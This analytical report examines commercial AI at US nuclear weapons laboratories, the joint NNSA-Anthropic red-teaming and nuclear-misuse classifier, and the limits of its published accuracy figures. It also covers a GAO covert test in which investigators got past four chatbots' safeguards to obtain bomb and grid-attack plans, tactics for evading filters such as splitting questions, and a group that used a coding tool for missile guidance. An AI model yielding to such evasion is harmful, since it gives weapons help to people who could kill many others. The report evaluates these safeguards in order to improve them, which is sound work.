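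The long-run costs are hard to compare. Anthropic and several other companies offered their services to federal agencies for $1 a year per agency, which is no guide to the eventual price. Other research may also lose funding. Reports have claimed that Gil's office is diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission, but Gil disputed this in his interview with Zhang.

### What happened when a supplier disappeared

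Anthropic's removal from government in 2026 was an unplanned test of what happens when agencies lose a supplier, and the results varied widely. At the Treasury, about 100 engineers had been using Claude to write code, and a spokesman said they had moved easily to other products, including OpenAI's and Google's (FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). The State Department had built its internal chatbot on several companies' models, and a person who knew the system thought the order had proved this approach right. NASA had two chatbots that relied on Claude, one still in planning, and no obvious replacement.

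The Department of Health and Human Services was disrupted more because it cut off access so quickly. An official there told The Hill (2026) that thousands of employees had only a few hours to save their work and that some lost chats and code. The official acknowledged that equivalent tools existed. The damage came from the sudden cutoff and from keeping work inside the product, and a laboratory can easily guard against both.

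Replacing a model on classified systems is harder. Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that, until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. A person familiar with the matter told them that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, expected removing Claude to be "painful for all involved".

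Much less is known about the laboratories. FedScoop found that, besides Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley, Idaho National Laboratory was trying out Claude for coding. Some national laboratories had obtained Claude through the General Services Administration's agreement (Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*). The Energy Department did not answer FedScoop's questions about phasing it out. The weapons laboratories were lucky that the model on Venado came from OpenAI. If the order had named OpenAI instead, they would have lost the only frontier model publicly known to be running on that machine.

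Defenders of the partnerships can reply that no single company is essential, because the department has agreements with many. Lockheed Martin, which makes missiles and aircraft for the Pentagon, gave this some support when it said that it expected little disruption from dropping Claude because it did not depend on any one supplier of language models (Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk ‘effective immediately’* (2026)). The Treasury's experience also supports the reply, at least for coding. But the Treasury's experience weakens the premise that laboratories need the very best model, since engineers who can switch products so easily were probably getting little from one that they could not get from another.

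A second company's model can serve as a backup on a classified network only if it has been installed and approved in advance and staff know how to use it. A memorandum with the company is not enough. Several suppliers may also depend on the same hardware or cloud. NNSA runs its classified cloud with Amazon Web Services, and Nvidia provides chips for Venado and is helping to build two supercomputers at Argonne. Oak Ridge's choice of AMD spreads the risk a little.

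Having several suppliers also does not settle who decides how a laboratory may use a model. Salem reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company's agreement with the Pentagon prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. So after turning away from Anthropic, the Pentagon chose a competitor that claimed similar limits, though on terms the Pentagon accepted.

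The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was concerned about a different kind of dependence. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing national security work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear is more plausible for a cloud service than for a copy behind an air gap, which the supplier cannot alter from outside. The government, not Anthropic, ended the relationship, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to keep providing its models at nominal cost for as long as the changeover took (Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei apologises for internal memo criticising Trump*).

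Dependence on a vendor seems manageable for unclassified work but a serious problem for classified work. An open model on the classified network, even a somewhat weaker one, would be an inexpensive backup.

### What the companies gain

The companies' clearest gain is feedback from experts, which OpenAI and Anthropic both sought at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session. Few companies could hire so many specialists. It isn't publicly known whether the feedback improved a later model.

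OpenAI also cites access to hard problems and scientific facilities as a reason for the partnership. The companies themselves have documented this access but have said little about what they learned from it.

OpenAI's memorandum with the department sets out a path to follow-on agreements, and Anthropic has said it hopes to expand its existing arrangements. The department also required large teams applying for its $293 million in research funding to include a private-sector partner, and encouraged small teams to do so, Wilkinson reports. This does not show that a donation or a cheap license leads to a contract. The Pentagon's agreements with four AI companies came in the same period as the laboratory partnerships, but nobody has shown that one led to the other.

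The gain in reputation is plausible but harder to measure. Anthropic called its work at Livermore a "blueprint" for government research and advertised it as one of the largest deployments of its kind in the laboratory system. Being able to name a nuclear weapons laboratory as a customer presumably helps a company reassure a bank or a hospital, though there is no public evidence of sales won this way. Partnership may also bring political influence. On the day OpenAI announced its memorandum, it sent the White House detailed recommendations on federal science policy, including an argument for wider access to frontier models, though any effect on policy is still speculative.

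## The case for joint work on nuclear misuse safeguards

Even if weapons scientists found commercial models useless, the government would have good reason to test them. The public uses the same models, and someone may ask one for help with a nuclear weapon. Supporters of joint testing argue that only government experts can judge how much help that person would get, because the correct answers are secret. This argument is strong, but it is harder to tell from the published results how well the safeguards developed from this testing work.

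### Why a company cannot grade its own model

To test whether a model would help with a dangerous task, a developer asks it questions and compares its answers with the correct ones. In most fields, the developer can find the correct answers by hiring specialists and consulting published research. For nuclear weapons, the correct answers to the most important questions are Restricted Data, which a company cannot lawfully keep in its office.

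If a model gives the dimensions of a weapon part, a physicist at the company might find the answer plausible, while a Livermore designer could see at once whether the part would work. Without the designer, the company could release a model that gives real help with building a weapon, or it could needlessly frustrate nuclear engineering students by blocking harmless answers that sound alarming.

Hiring a retired weapons designer does not solve the problem, because secrecy law still binds the designer, and telling colleagues that an answer is right could disclose a secret. The testers cannot use the public chatbot either, because their questions could reveal secrets. They need the model on a network approved for classified information, which requires the company's help.

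Anthropic says that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes the risks of nuclear misuse hard for a company to evaluate alone. Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator of NNSA, said that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation", according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*.

The case for joint work is strongest for the design of nuclear explosives. It is weaker for a radiological "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material and does not require a secret design. Companies hire their own experts for such risks. Anthropic advertised for a specialist in chemical weapons or explosives who also knew about dirty bombs, and OpenAI offered up to $455,000 for a researcher in biological and chemical weapons, according to Antena 3's *Anunțuri de angajare de la OpenAI și Anthropic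 provoacă îngrijorare*, a Romanian report based on one by the BBC. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also hiring analysts in July 2026 to prevent nuclear, chemical and biological harm.

The technology researcher Stephanie Hare asked whether AI systems can ever safely handle sensitive information about explosives and radiological weapons, and pointed out that no treaty covers this work. Her question applies more to expertise that companies develop themselves than to NNSA's tests, in which the government keeps the secrets.

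### From red-teaming to a classifier

Anthropic and NNSA began their joint work in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. NNSA staff tested it in a Top Secret environment, where they could ask about classified information and compare the answers with what they knew.

The testers were checking whether someone could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. By November 2024 they had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the pilot was to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not publish the findings but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so those groups could run their own tests. A month before Anthropic announced the work, President Biden had directed the Energy Department and other agencies to conduct AI safety tests in classified settings.

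After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to work on a safeguard. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that help to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency drew on its red-teaming to write the list, and kept it at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. This is probably the cleverest part of the arrangement, because it told Anthropic what suspicious conversations look like without revealing the secrets that make them dangerous.

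A list like this has to leave things out. If only a secret detail distinguishes a dangerous question from an innocent one, NNSA presumably cannot include it. Anthropic has to rely on the agency's judgment about which signs matter, and outsiders cannot check the list.

Anthropic's staff then used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or benign. They needed example conversations to test it, but NNSA could not share secret ones and Anthropic did not want to expose its users' chats. Anthropic therefore generated artificial conversations from prompts that NNSA supplied, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The company ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic refined the classifier in response to the agency's comments, and the two repeated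 the process.

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on part of live Claude traffic. It also promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. A competitor would still have to connect the tool to its own systems and pay people to review flagged conversations.

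### What 96 percent accuracy means

Anthropic published three results from the preliminary test:

- The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful examples, and so missed 5.2 percent.
- It flagged none of the harmless examples.
- It labeled 96.2 percent of all the examples correctly.

The company concluded that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The test was too small to support that conclusion.

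Anthropic did not say how many examples were harmless, but the three percentages allow an estimate. Every error was a missed harmful example, so about 73 percent of the examples must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). For instance, a set of 316 examples, 231 harmful and 85 harmless, would produce the published figures if the classifier missed 12. This total is based on the assumption that the published percentages came from the 300-odd prompts that FedScoop reported.

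A classifier that raises no false alarms on 85 harmless conversations may still raise some on the next 85. If the true false-alarm rate is *r*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. A test with no false alarms in 85 harmless conversations therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the rate is below about 3.5 percent.

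At a false positive rate of 3.5 percent, the classifier would flag 35,000 of every million harmless conversations. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot establish that.

| Harmless examples tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate | Flagged per million harmless conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 3.5% | 35,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
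| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

False alarms matter so much because real attempts to build a bomb are very rare. Suppose a million harmless conversations come with 100 harmful ones. The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. If it also flagged 35,000 harmless conversations, only about one flag in 370 would be genuine. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, only about one flag in 12 would be genuine.

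The million conversations in this example should be ones about nuclear subjects, since the harmless test examples presumably resembled those. Most people ask Claude about other things, such as recipes or cover letters, which the classifier should rarely mistake for questions about weapons. The calculation also covers only the classifier, not Anthropic's second stage of review.

The headline accuracy figure is an even weaker guide to performance on live traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.99 percent accurate and useless. The detection rate is more useful. Based on about 230 harmful examples, the estimated rate is between 91 and 97 percent for conversations like those in the test.

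Someone trying to build a weapon would probably have many conversations. If the classifier missed 5.2 percent of them at random, only about one person in 7,000 would get through three in a row unnoticed. But people who try to evade a filter look for wording that works and use it again, or they break a dangerous question into innocent-looking pieces. The published test does not measure how well the classifier detects either tactic. Anthropic also did not say whether the final figures came from new examples or from ones it had already used to refine the classifier. Reusing examples would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

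The classifier produced no false alarms in the test, but it did in live use. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic's second stage, called hierarchical summarization, reviews several flagged conversations together, and it identified these as harmless. Anthropic reports this as a sign that real conversations are harder to sort than artificial ones, and it is a good argument for having the second stage. But the company didn't say how many false alarms there were, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate was close to zero or close to 3.5 percent.

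The classifier also correctly flagged some conversations. Anthropic gives the example of its own red-teamers, who were testing Claude with deliberately worrying prompts and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the artificial prompts, because the testers did not write their questions with the classifier in mind. But they were not real would-be weapon builders, and Anthropic did not report how many of their prompts the classifier missed.

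### Whether the model has anything to reveal

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help someone build a nuclear weapon as security theater. According to the AI Now Institute, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless.

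Khlaaf is right that a model cannot recite a secret document it has never seen. Anthropic did not publish what the red-teamers found, so outsiders have little reason to think otherwise. The red-teamers may have found that Claude gave no dangerous answers, in which case the classifier is a precaution against a problem that nobody has observed.

Supporters can answer that someone may be able to work out a secret from public information. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. A model that has learned from a vast amount of physics and engineering might be able to do something similar, faster and for people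 with less training.

But Phillips was an undergraduate working from a library in 1976, so a chatbot may add rather little to what a determined person can already do. Anyone with a paper design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a weapon, and governments guard those materials and no model can supply them. The example shows that dangerous knowledge can come from public sources, but not that a model makes a bomb more likely.

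Khlaaf's argument also depends on the assumption that Claude's training data contained no nuclear secrets. Most secrets were probably absent, but only someone who knows them can check. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, and old government documents sometimes contain unmarked Restricted Data. NNSA's red-teaming is one of the few ways to find out whether a model was trained on any of it. Her objection can therefore be seen as a reason to do the testing, even if it counts against the classifier.

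Future models are also a worry, because a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides little evidence about models that can write and run physics simulations for hours at a time. The more a model can work out for itself, the less it matters whether the answer was in its training data. Building a safeguard before a model needs one is sensible, especially since this one took Anthropic and NNSA more than a year.

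A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, according to JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance*. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group went back to Claude to find out why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had put a working device into use. As far as the published account goes, the group needed no secrets from Claude, only the programming and engineering work that Claude supplied. A nuclear weapon is a far harder project, but it also involves a great deal of ordinary engineering that no classification rule covers.

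The classifier may be worth having even if a model can give no useful help with building a nuclear weapon. A person who repeatedly asks a chatbot how to build one has revealed an intention, and the company can close the account or alert the authorities. Anthropic can make this argument because the classifier flags worrying conversations whether or not the answers would work. This is a more modest argument than saying that the classifier keeps people from obtaining nuclear secrets.

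### The GAO test of chatbots

A government test of four popular chatbots was widely reported in November 2026, but it did not include nuclear or radiological weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring without telling the companies. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, two of the chatbots gave information for a vehicle bomb meant to kill many people, and the other two gave information for an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted at first by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. Investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

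GAO found that the information was not new, but that the models put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. This partly supports the first reply to Khlaaf, but GAO did not measure how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine. Anthropic raised this objection in its response, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its task, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reported.

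There are other reasons for caution. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the models' answers, outside sources and their own experience. They ran only one test per model, which GAO agreed was too few for statistical significance or for comparing the models. One model suggested a date for an event that was not taking place, and others supplied inaccurate maps or overlooked walls.

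OpenAI later replayed the requests behind 325 of the responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. GAO's report does not include an independent check of that result.

GAO could run this covert test with a subscription because its investigators could check the information through research, site visits and expert interviews. The same approach would not work for nuclear secrets, because checking a weapon design would require people cleared for Restricted Data, which in practice means NNSA and the weapons laboratories.

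Only one company suspended an investigator's account after GAO's test, and by then the investigators already had their information. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. Similarly, a nuclear classifier that flags conversations for later review would do little to stop someone who can get what they need in an afternoon. It would help more against a long project, in which a person comes back many times.

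Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation, is about to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee. She plans an early hearing on AI risks when the new Congress meets in January, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). She told FedScoop that she would look into requiring more rigorous safety tests.

### Other developers, and the break in 2026

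In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models, test their models for national security risks before release. Such tests can overlap with NNSA's, but the agreements covered national security in general and do not show that nuclear weapons experts examined each model. The OpenAI model on Venado and the memoranda that OpenAI, Google and others signed with the Energy Department are for using models and cooperating on science, and weapons scientists can use a model without systematically testing whether it would help a terrorist.

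Sharing the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum could spread it more widely, but sharing is voluntary, and joining the forum does not commit a company to running the classifier. Adoption may be harder than the technical work. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude before they drew up their indicators, some of which may suit Claude better than other models.

The government's break with Anthropic in 2026 left it unclear whether the joint testing would continue, and the court rulings against the break did not require NNSA to resume it.

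The classifier, however, runs on Anthropic's computers, and Anthropic did not need NNSA's permission to leave it on. In a long break, the company would lose the chance to have experts test newer models and update the indicators. Its 2026 job advertisements show that it was still spending money on the problem, but its own staff could not replace NNSA's access to classified information.

Claude stayed on sale to the public during the dispute, so it still needed testing. NNSA could make its safety tests less vulnerable to another such break by keeping them legally separate from its contracts to use models.

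### Evidence that would show the safeguards work

NNSA could publish a good deal about its tests without revealing secrets. It could name each model it tested, give the date, and say whether the model's answers would have given meaningful help beyond public sources. A short statement like this would not help a weapon builder much unless it showed that a model still on sale had failed. In that case, NNSA could wait to publish until the company had fixed the problem.

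The most valuable evidence would come from a controlled comparison. Two groups with similar training would work on the same weapon-related problems, one with the model and the other with only a library and a search engine, and cleared experts would grade the results. The questions and answers would have to stay classified, but NNSA could publish the size of the difference. Anthropic said GAO's test lacked such a comparison, and published accounts of the company's own work with NNSA don't describe one either.

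The classifier needs a much larger test with harder examples. To show a false-alarm rate below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would have to run it on about 3,000 harmless nuclear conversations without a false alarm, or on more if there were a few. These should include conversations with students, historians, novelists and people worried about the news. People from outside the company should write the harmful examples and try to evade the classifier, as GAO's investigators did with the chatbots' safeguards.

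Anthropic could also publish how many conversations the classifier flagged, how many turned out to be harmless after review, and how many led it to close an account. It already publishes other kinds of misuse cases. PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the company described attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Confirmed nuclear cases, described in the same way, would be stronger evidence than any test with artificial prompts. If there were none, however, that could mean either that nobody had tried or that the classifier had missed them.

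Even excellent safeguards on Claude would not cover other models. Someone Anthropic bans can switch to a competitor, or download a capable open model and run it where no company can see the conversation. By the time Anthropic closed the Yemeni group's accounts, the group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude. A classifier on a company's servers cannot protect against a model running on someone's own computer, so NNSA's experts would have to test open models before the developers publish the weights.

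## The arms control and nonproliferation objection

Arms control advocates worry more about governments that already have nuclear weapons than about new people getting them, which is what Anthropic and NNSA built their nuclear classifier to prevent. They fear that commercial AI will help US laboratories design new warheads faster, that Russia and China will respond by doing the same, and that nuclear weapons treaties will weaken further.

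Critics rarely set out this whole argument. Tri-Valley CAREs, a citizens' group that monitors Livermore, comes closest when it warns that AI could speed up weapons modernization while public oversight stays the same or gets harder. The Los Alamos Study Group, which does similar work in New Mexico, says NNSA has begun to use AI throughout warhead design and production. Others object to the weapons program whatever tools the designers use. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that NNSA is risking nuclear instability by rushing to make plutonium cores, known as pits.

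In July 2026 more than 200 Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and others met at the Vatican to discuss AI and nuclear war. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part. The meeting's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), calls on nuclear-armed states to halt "renewed arms racing". But its demands about AI in nuclear forces concern launch decisions and cyberattacks, and it does not mention the weapons laboratories.

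### Faster and cheaper warheads

Nuclear weapons programs are so slow that governments have time to change their minds. In *Remarks at SW21*, a speech to a conference on strategic weapons, Williams (2026) complained that the B61-12 bomb took from 2008 to 2024 and a change to the W88 submarine warhead took 13 years. Both were updates of existing weapons. Opponents of new warheads can see the same delay as a safeguard, because Congress votes on the money every year. In 2005 it stopped funding an earlier nuclear bunker-buster that was still under study. If warheads become quick and cheap to design, the argument goes, governments will build some they would otherwise have dropped.

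NNSA intends to move faster. Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities* describes a team, set up in 2025, that aims to cut the time for fielding a weapon from 10 years to between three and five. Williams wants the team to deliver two new nuclear capabilities by 2028. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang 2026) found hints of three new designs, one of them probably a bunker-buster, in the budget request for fiscal year 2027. The request would raise spending on rapid development from $305 million to $499 million.

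It is harder to say how much of the speed would come from AI. Williams said that AI was "central to NNSA's future" and that the agency would spend $600 million on it in 2026. According to the Los Alamos Study Group, Los Alamos and Livermore both reported that they had made warhead design computation 20 times faster. But computing is only part of a weapons program. If it takes up a tenth of a ten-year schedule, a 20-fold speedup still leaves a program of about nine years. Computing would have to take up more than half of the schedule for the same speedup to shorten it to five years. The laboratories' figure also does not show how much commercial models contributed.

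The slower work is pit production. NNSA asked for $4.9 billion for it and related facilities, about ten times its request for rapid development. The Study Group reports that finding staff is still the biggest obstacle officials name. Fox News reported that Senator Jack Reed has also warned that the agency is under strain, particularly after the dismissal of hundreds of trained people. Williams credits managers who accepted more risk for the early completion of another bomb, the B61-13.

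AI may also help with production. One of the Genesis Mission's 26 published challenges is meant to improve coordination between warhead designers and manufacturers, according to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. But Congress ordered the rapid development program itself in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, and so far commercial AI looks like a modest aid to a buildup the government had already chosen. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher, takes a similar view of the technology, telling the magazine that "AI is just another way of doing computers."

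The argument also depends on new kinds of warhead being dangerous. Williams says the country needs "more, different, and better" weapons, particularly for regional conflicts, and that the main purpose of deterrence is to stop an adversary from using nuclear weapons first. Critics reply that leaders may be more willing to use a small, precise weapon. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026 criticized the belief that lower-yield weapons are "a more viable option" in war, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026). There is little evidence to settle the disagreement, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

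Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group exaggerates when he predicts that new weapons will enter the pipeline with "zero public and congressional debate". Congress has to approve the money, and Liang found the new designs in public budget documents. But those documents contain little detail, and a faster program would leave less time for questions.

### An arms race or a capabilities race

In his essay for War on the Rocks, Williams called for "prompt, precise, and proportional weapons beyond the program of record", meaning weapons in addition to those the government has already scheduled. He accepted that this raises questions about an arms race, but argued that the "capabilities race" he sees with Russia and China is different and centers on advanced science and manufacturing.

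Williams has a point if an arms race means a race to build the most warheads. The US stockpile fell from a peak of 31,255 warheads to 3,748 in 2023, as Steven Miller notes in a 2026 report by Pugwash, an organization of scientists who work against nuclear dangers. Nobody is proposing to return to that peak. In his speech, Williams denied that the country was repeating the buildup of the 1950s and 1960s.

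Countries can also race to build better weapons, and Williams describes such a race in the same speech. He wants to deliver new capabilities "at a pace that our enemies cannot hope to match", and warns that "the prize for second place is subjugation or annihilation". These are capabilities to destroy things with nuclear weapons, so it is hard to see what the new name changes. The reassurance about numbers is also limited. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told lawmakers in May that the country was producing nuclear weapons at levels not seen since the Cold War, according to a summary of a Fox News report in Nuclear Policy News (2026). Current policy is to make 80 pits a year, but NNSA's draft environmental study also evaluates making up to 205.

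Critics also reject Williams's claim that fast American design will discourage rivals, and expect rivals to want the same ability. Both predictions assume that Russia and China respond to what the United States does. Yet Williams also says that only the United States paused its modernization after the Cold War, and that its rivals refused to follow. If those rivals build for their own reasons, American speed may not discourage them either. Critics have a similar difficulty, because they need to show that American restraint would have some effect on rivals. Their best evidence is the history of negotiated limits, under which Washington and Moscow both made deep cuts. That history is much weaker evidence for restraint without an agreement.

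Supporters of the weapons program also argue that deterrence needs a credible stockpile, and that the United States can't leave its arsenal unchanged while other countries expand theirs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found that the number of deployed warheads worldwide grew during 2025 and that every nuclear-armed state was modernizing, according to a summary by the Arms Control Association. This growth is a good reason to keep existing warheads reliable. It supports building new types only if the current arsenal leaves a gap that an adversary might exploit, and whether it does has little to do with AI.

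American officials have made it easier for rivals to see the AI program as part of an arms race. According to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, the Department of Energy posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win. Wright had already used the phrase "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies like this one are misdirecting AI policy.

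There is very little evidence of how Russia and China have reacted, and neither government appears to have commented publicly on the commercial models at Los Alamos. Their diplomats criticized the United States at the 2026 review of the Nonproliferation Treaty, but the criticism was about the end of nuclear arms limits. When President Trump announced nuclear tests in October 2025, China asked the United States to respect its test ban obligations, SpaceWar reported.

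*ИИ на службе ядерного арсенала* ("AI in the Service of the Nuclear Arsenal"), published in Russian by the commentary site Topwar in April 2026, presents ChatGPT on Venado as a tool for simulating nuclear weapons without tests and reports that some experts reject the idea of a direct race with China. It adds that knowledge of AI spreads around the world far more easily than nuclear material, which makes copying plausible. But Topwar does not represent the Russian government, and one article can't show what Russian weapons scientists think.

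Hardly any public evidence exists about AI in the Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories. The laboratories may be copying the United States, or may have started on their own. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a research group that favors military restraint, said in October 2025 that the three countries were "already in the midst" of an arms race. If he is right, commercial AI did not start the race, though it could speed it up.

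### What Article VI requires

The Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 rests on a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and all parties promise in Article VI to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The legal argument against AI in warhead design is that this promise obliges the United States to work toward ending the arms race, and designing new warheads faster prolongs it. On this argument, the United States acts against its duty when it uses commercial models for this work, and the companies help it do so.

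The dispute is over what Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. On a narrow reading, a government must negotiate sincerely, but the article does not forbid it to modernize its weapons in the meantime. On a broader reading, which the International Court of Justice adopted unanimously in a nonbinding 1996 advisory opinion, states must also bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion. In 2017 a US appeals court declined to enforce Article VI at the request of the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, because it found that the article does not create a rule that American courts can apply.

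For decades the United States defended itself by pointing to its record, which Miller groups into continuing arms control talks, a network of agreements that limited weapons, and large reductions in the stockpile. Christopher Ford, who has served as a US official, wrote in 2007 that the country had made "enormous progress" on Article VI. Miller argues that Washington could no longer use these defenses in 2026. There had been no formal negotiations since 2010, the stockpile had been roughly constant for a decade, and New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired that February.

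The United States can still say that it offered to talk, since it proposed multilateral discussions on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing at the treaty's review conference that spring. A Chinese official answered that his country had "no interest", and a Russian deputy foreign minister later said the conditions for such a dialogue were lacking. China and Russia replied that Washington had passed up chances to negotiate a successor to New START, and urged it to consider Moscow's proposal to keep to New START's limits for another year. Ray Acheson of the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will accused the nuclear-armed states and their allies of "gaslighting" the others (*The Gas Lights Are On and the Match is Lit*, 2026). Good faith is judged on a government's whole conduct, so both sides can find evidence for their position.

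Commercial AI models have only an indirect place in this dispute, because Article VI does not regulate design tools. Whether building new warheads without serious negotiations breaches the duty does not depend on whether the designers use AI. Faster design could still be evidence of bad faith, especially when the head of NNSA says that its era of "primarily emphasizing Stockpile Stewardship is over", but it would be evidence against the government's weapons policy more than against the AI partnerships.

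Governments do not seem to have raised the partnerships in the treaty meetings. *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process* (Alvira 2026) calls the discussion of AI there "vague and overarching". When governments discussed specific military technologies, they concentrated on AI in nuclear command systems and on hypersonic missiles, according to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. It closed on May 22, and disputes over Iran were the main reason it failed. Miller is somewhat reassured that earlier quarrels over Article VI did no lasting damage to the treaty.

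### Simulation and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed but never ratified it. Its preamble describes ending tests as a way to constrain improvements to nuclear weapons and stop the development of advanced new types, but the treaty does not restrict computer simulation.

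Better simulation might therefore defeat the purpose of the ban without violating it. Designers have reason to distrust a new warhead they can't test, which helps keep new types out of arsenals. If AI and supercomputers give them enough confidence to go ahead, the ban restrains them less. The ban would also restrain countries unequally, because those without comparable computers and test data would still need explosive tests to develop an advanced weapon. Critics of the weapons laboratories' university computing programs raised a similar concern in the 1990s.

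So far, the record better supports the opposite argument, that simulation helps arms control by reducing the need for explosive tests. The United States has not conducted one since 1992, and simulation is one reason its scientists can still vouch for the warheads. Marvin Adams, who ran NNSA's weapons programs under President Biden, said that "based on purely technical considerations" subcritical experiments and the rest of stockpile stewardship could supply the information the country needed (Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*). Williams, as President Trump's NNSA nominee, also saw no need for explosive tests. Taking away the laboratories' simulation tools to oppose new weapons would therefore be risky for arms control advocates who support the test ban, because scientists might then ask to test existing warheads.

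Both arguments can be right about different warheads. A surrogate model learns from past tests and simulations, so it is most reliable for designs close to ones that scientists have already studied. That makes it more trustworthy for an aging warhead that the United States tested before 1992 than for a new type. AI could let designers of a new type move further from the test data before anyone asked whether it needed an explosive test. Someone in the military or Congress might then ask for one after the agency had spent billions. The Rapid Capabilities Team's weapons are therefore a greater danger to the testing moratorium than the work on existing warheads, even if the same models support both.

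Presidents may also want tests for political reasons, which better simulation does not address. Officials who discussed testing in 2020 considered whether it would intimidate other nuclear powers in arms control talks. In January 2026, Williams said it was "certainly not my job to agree" with the president about testing and that Trump would make the decision (Salem 2026, *NNSA’s Williams*). After Trump's October 2025 announcement, Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warned that it could set off a chain reaction of testing by US adversaries and "blow apart" the Nonproliferation Treaty (GZERO Media).

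### Work against proliferation

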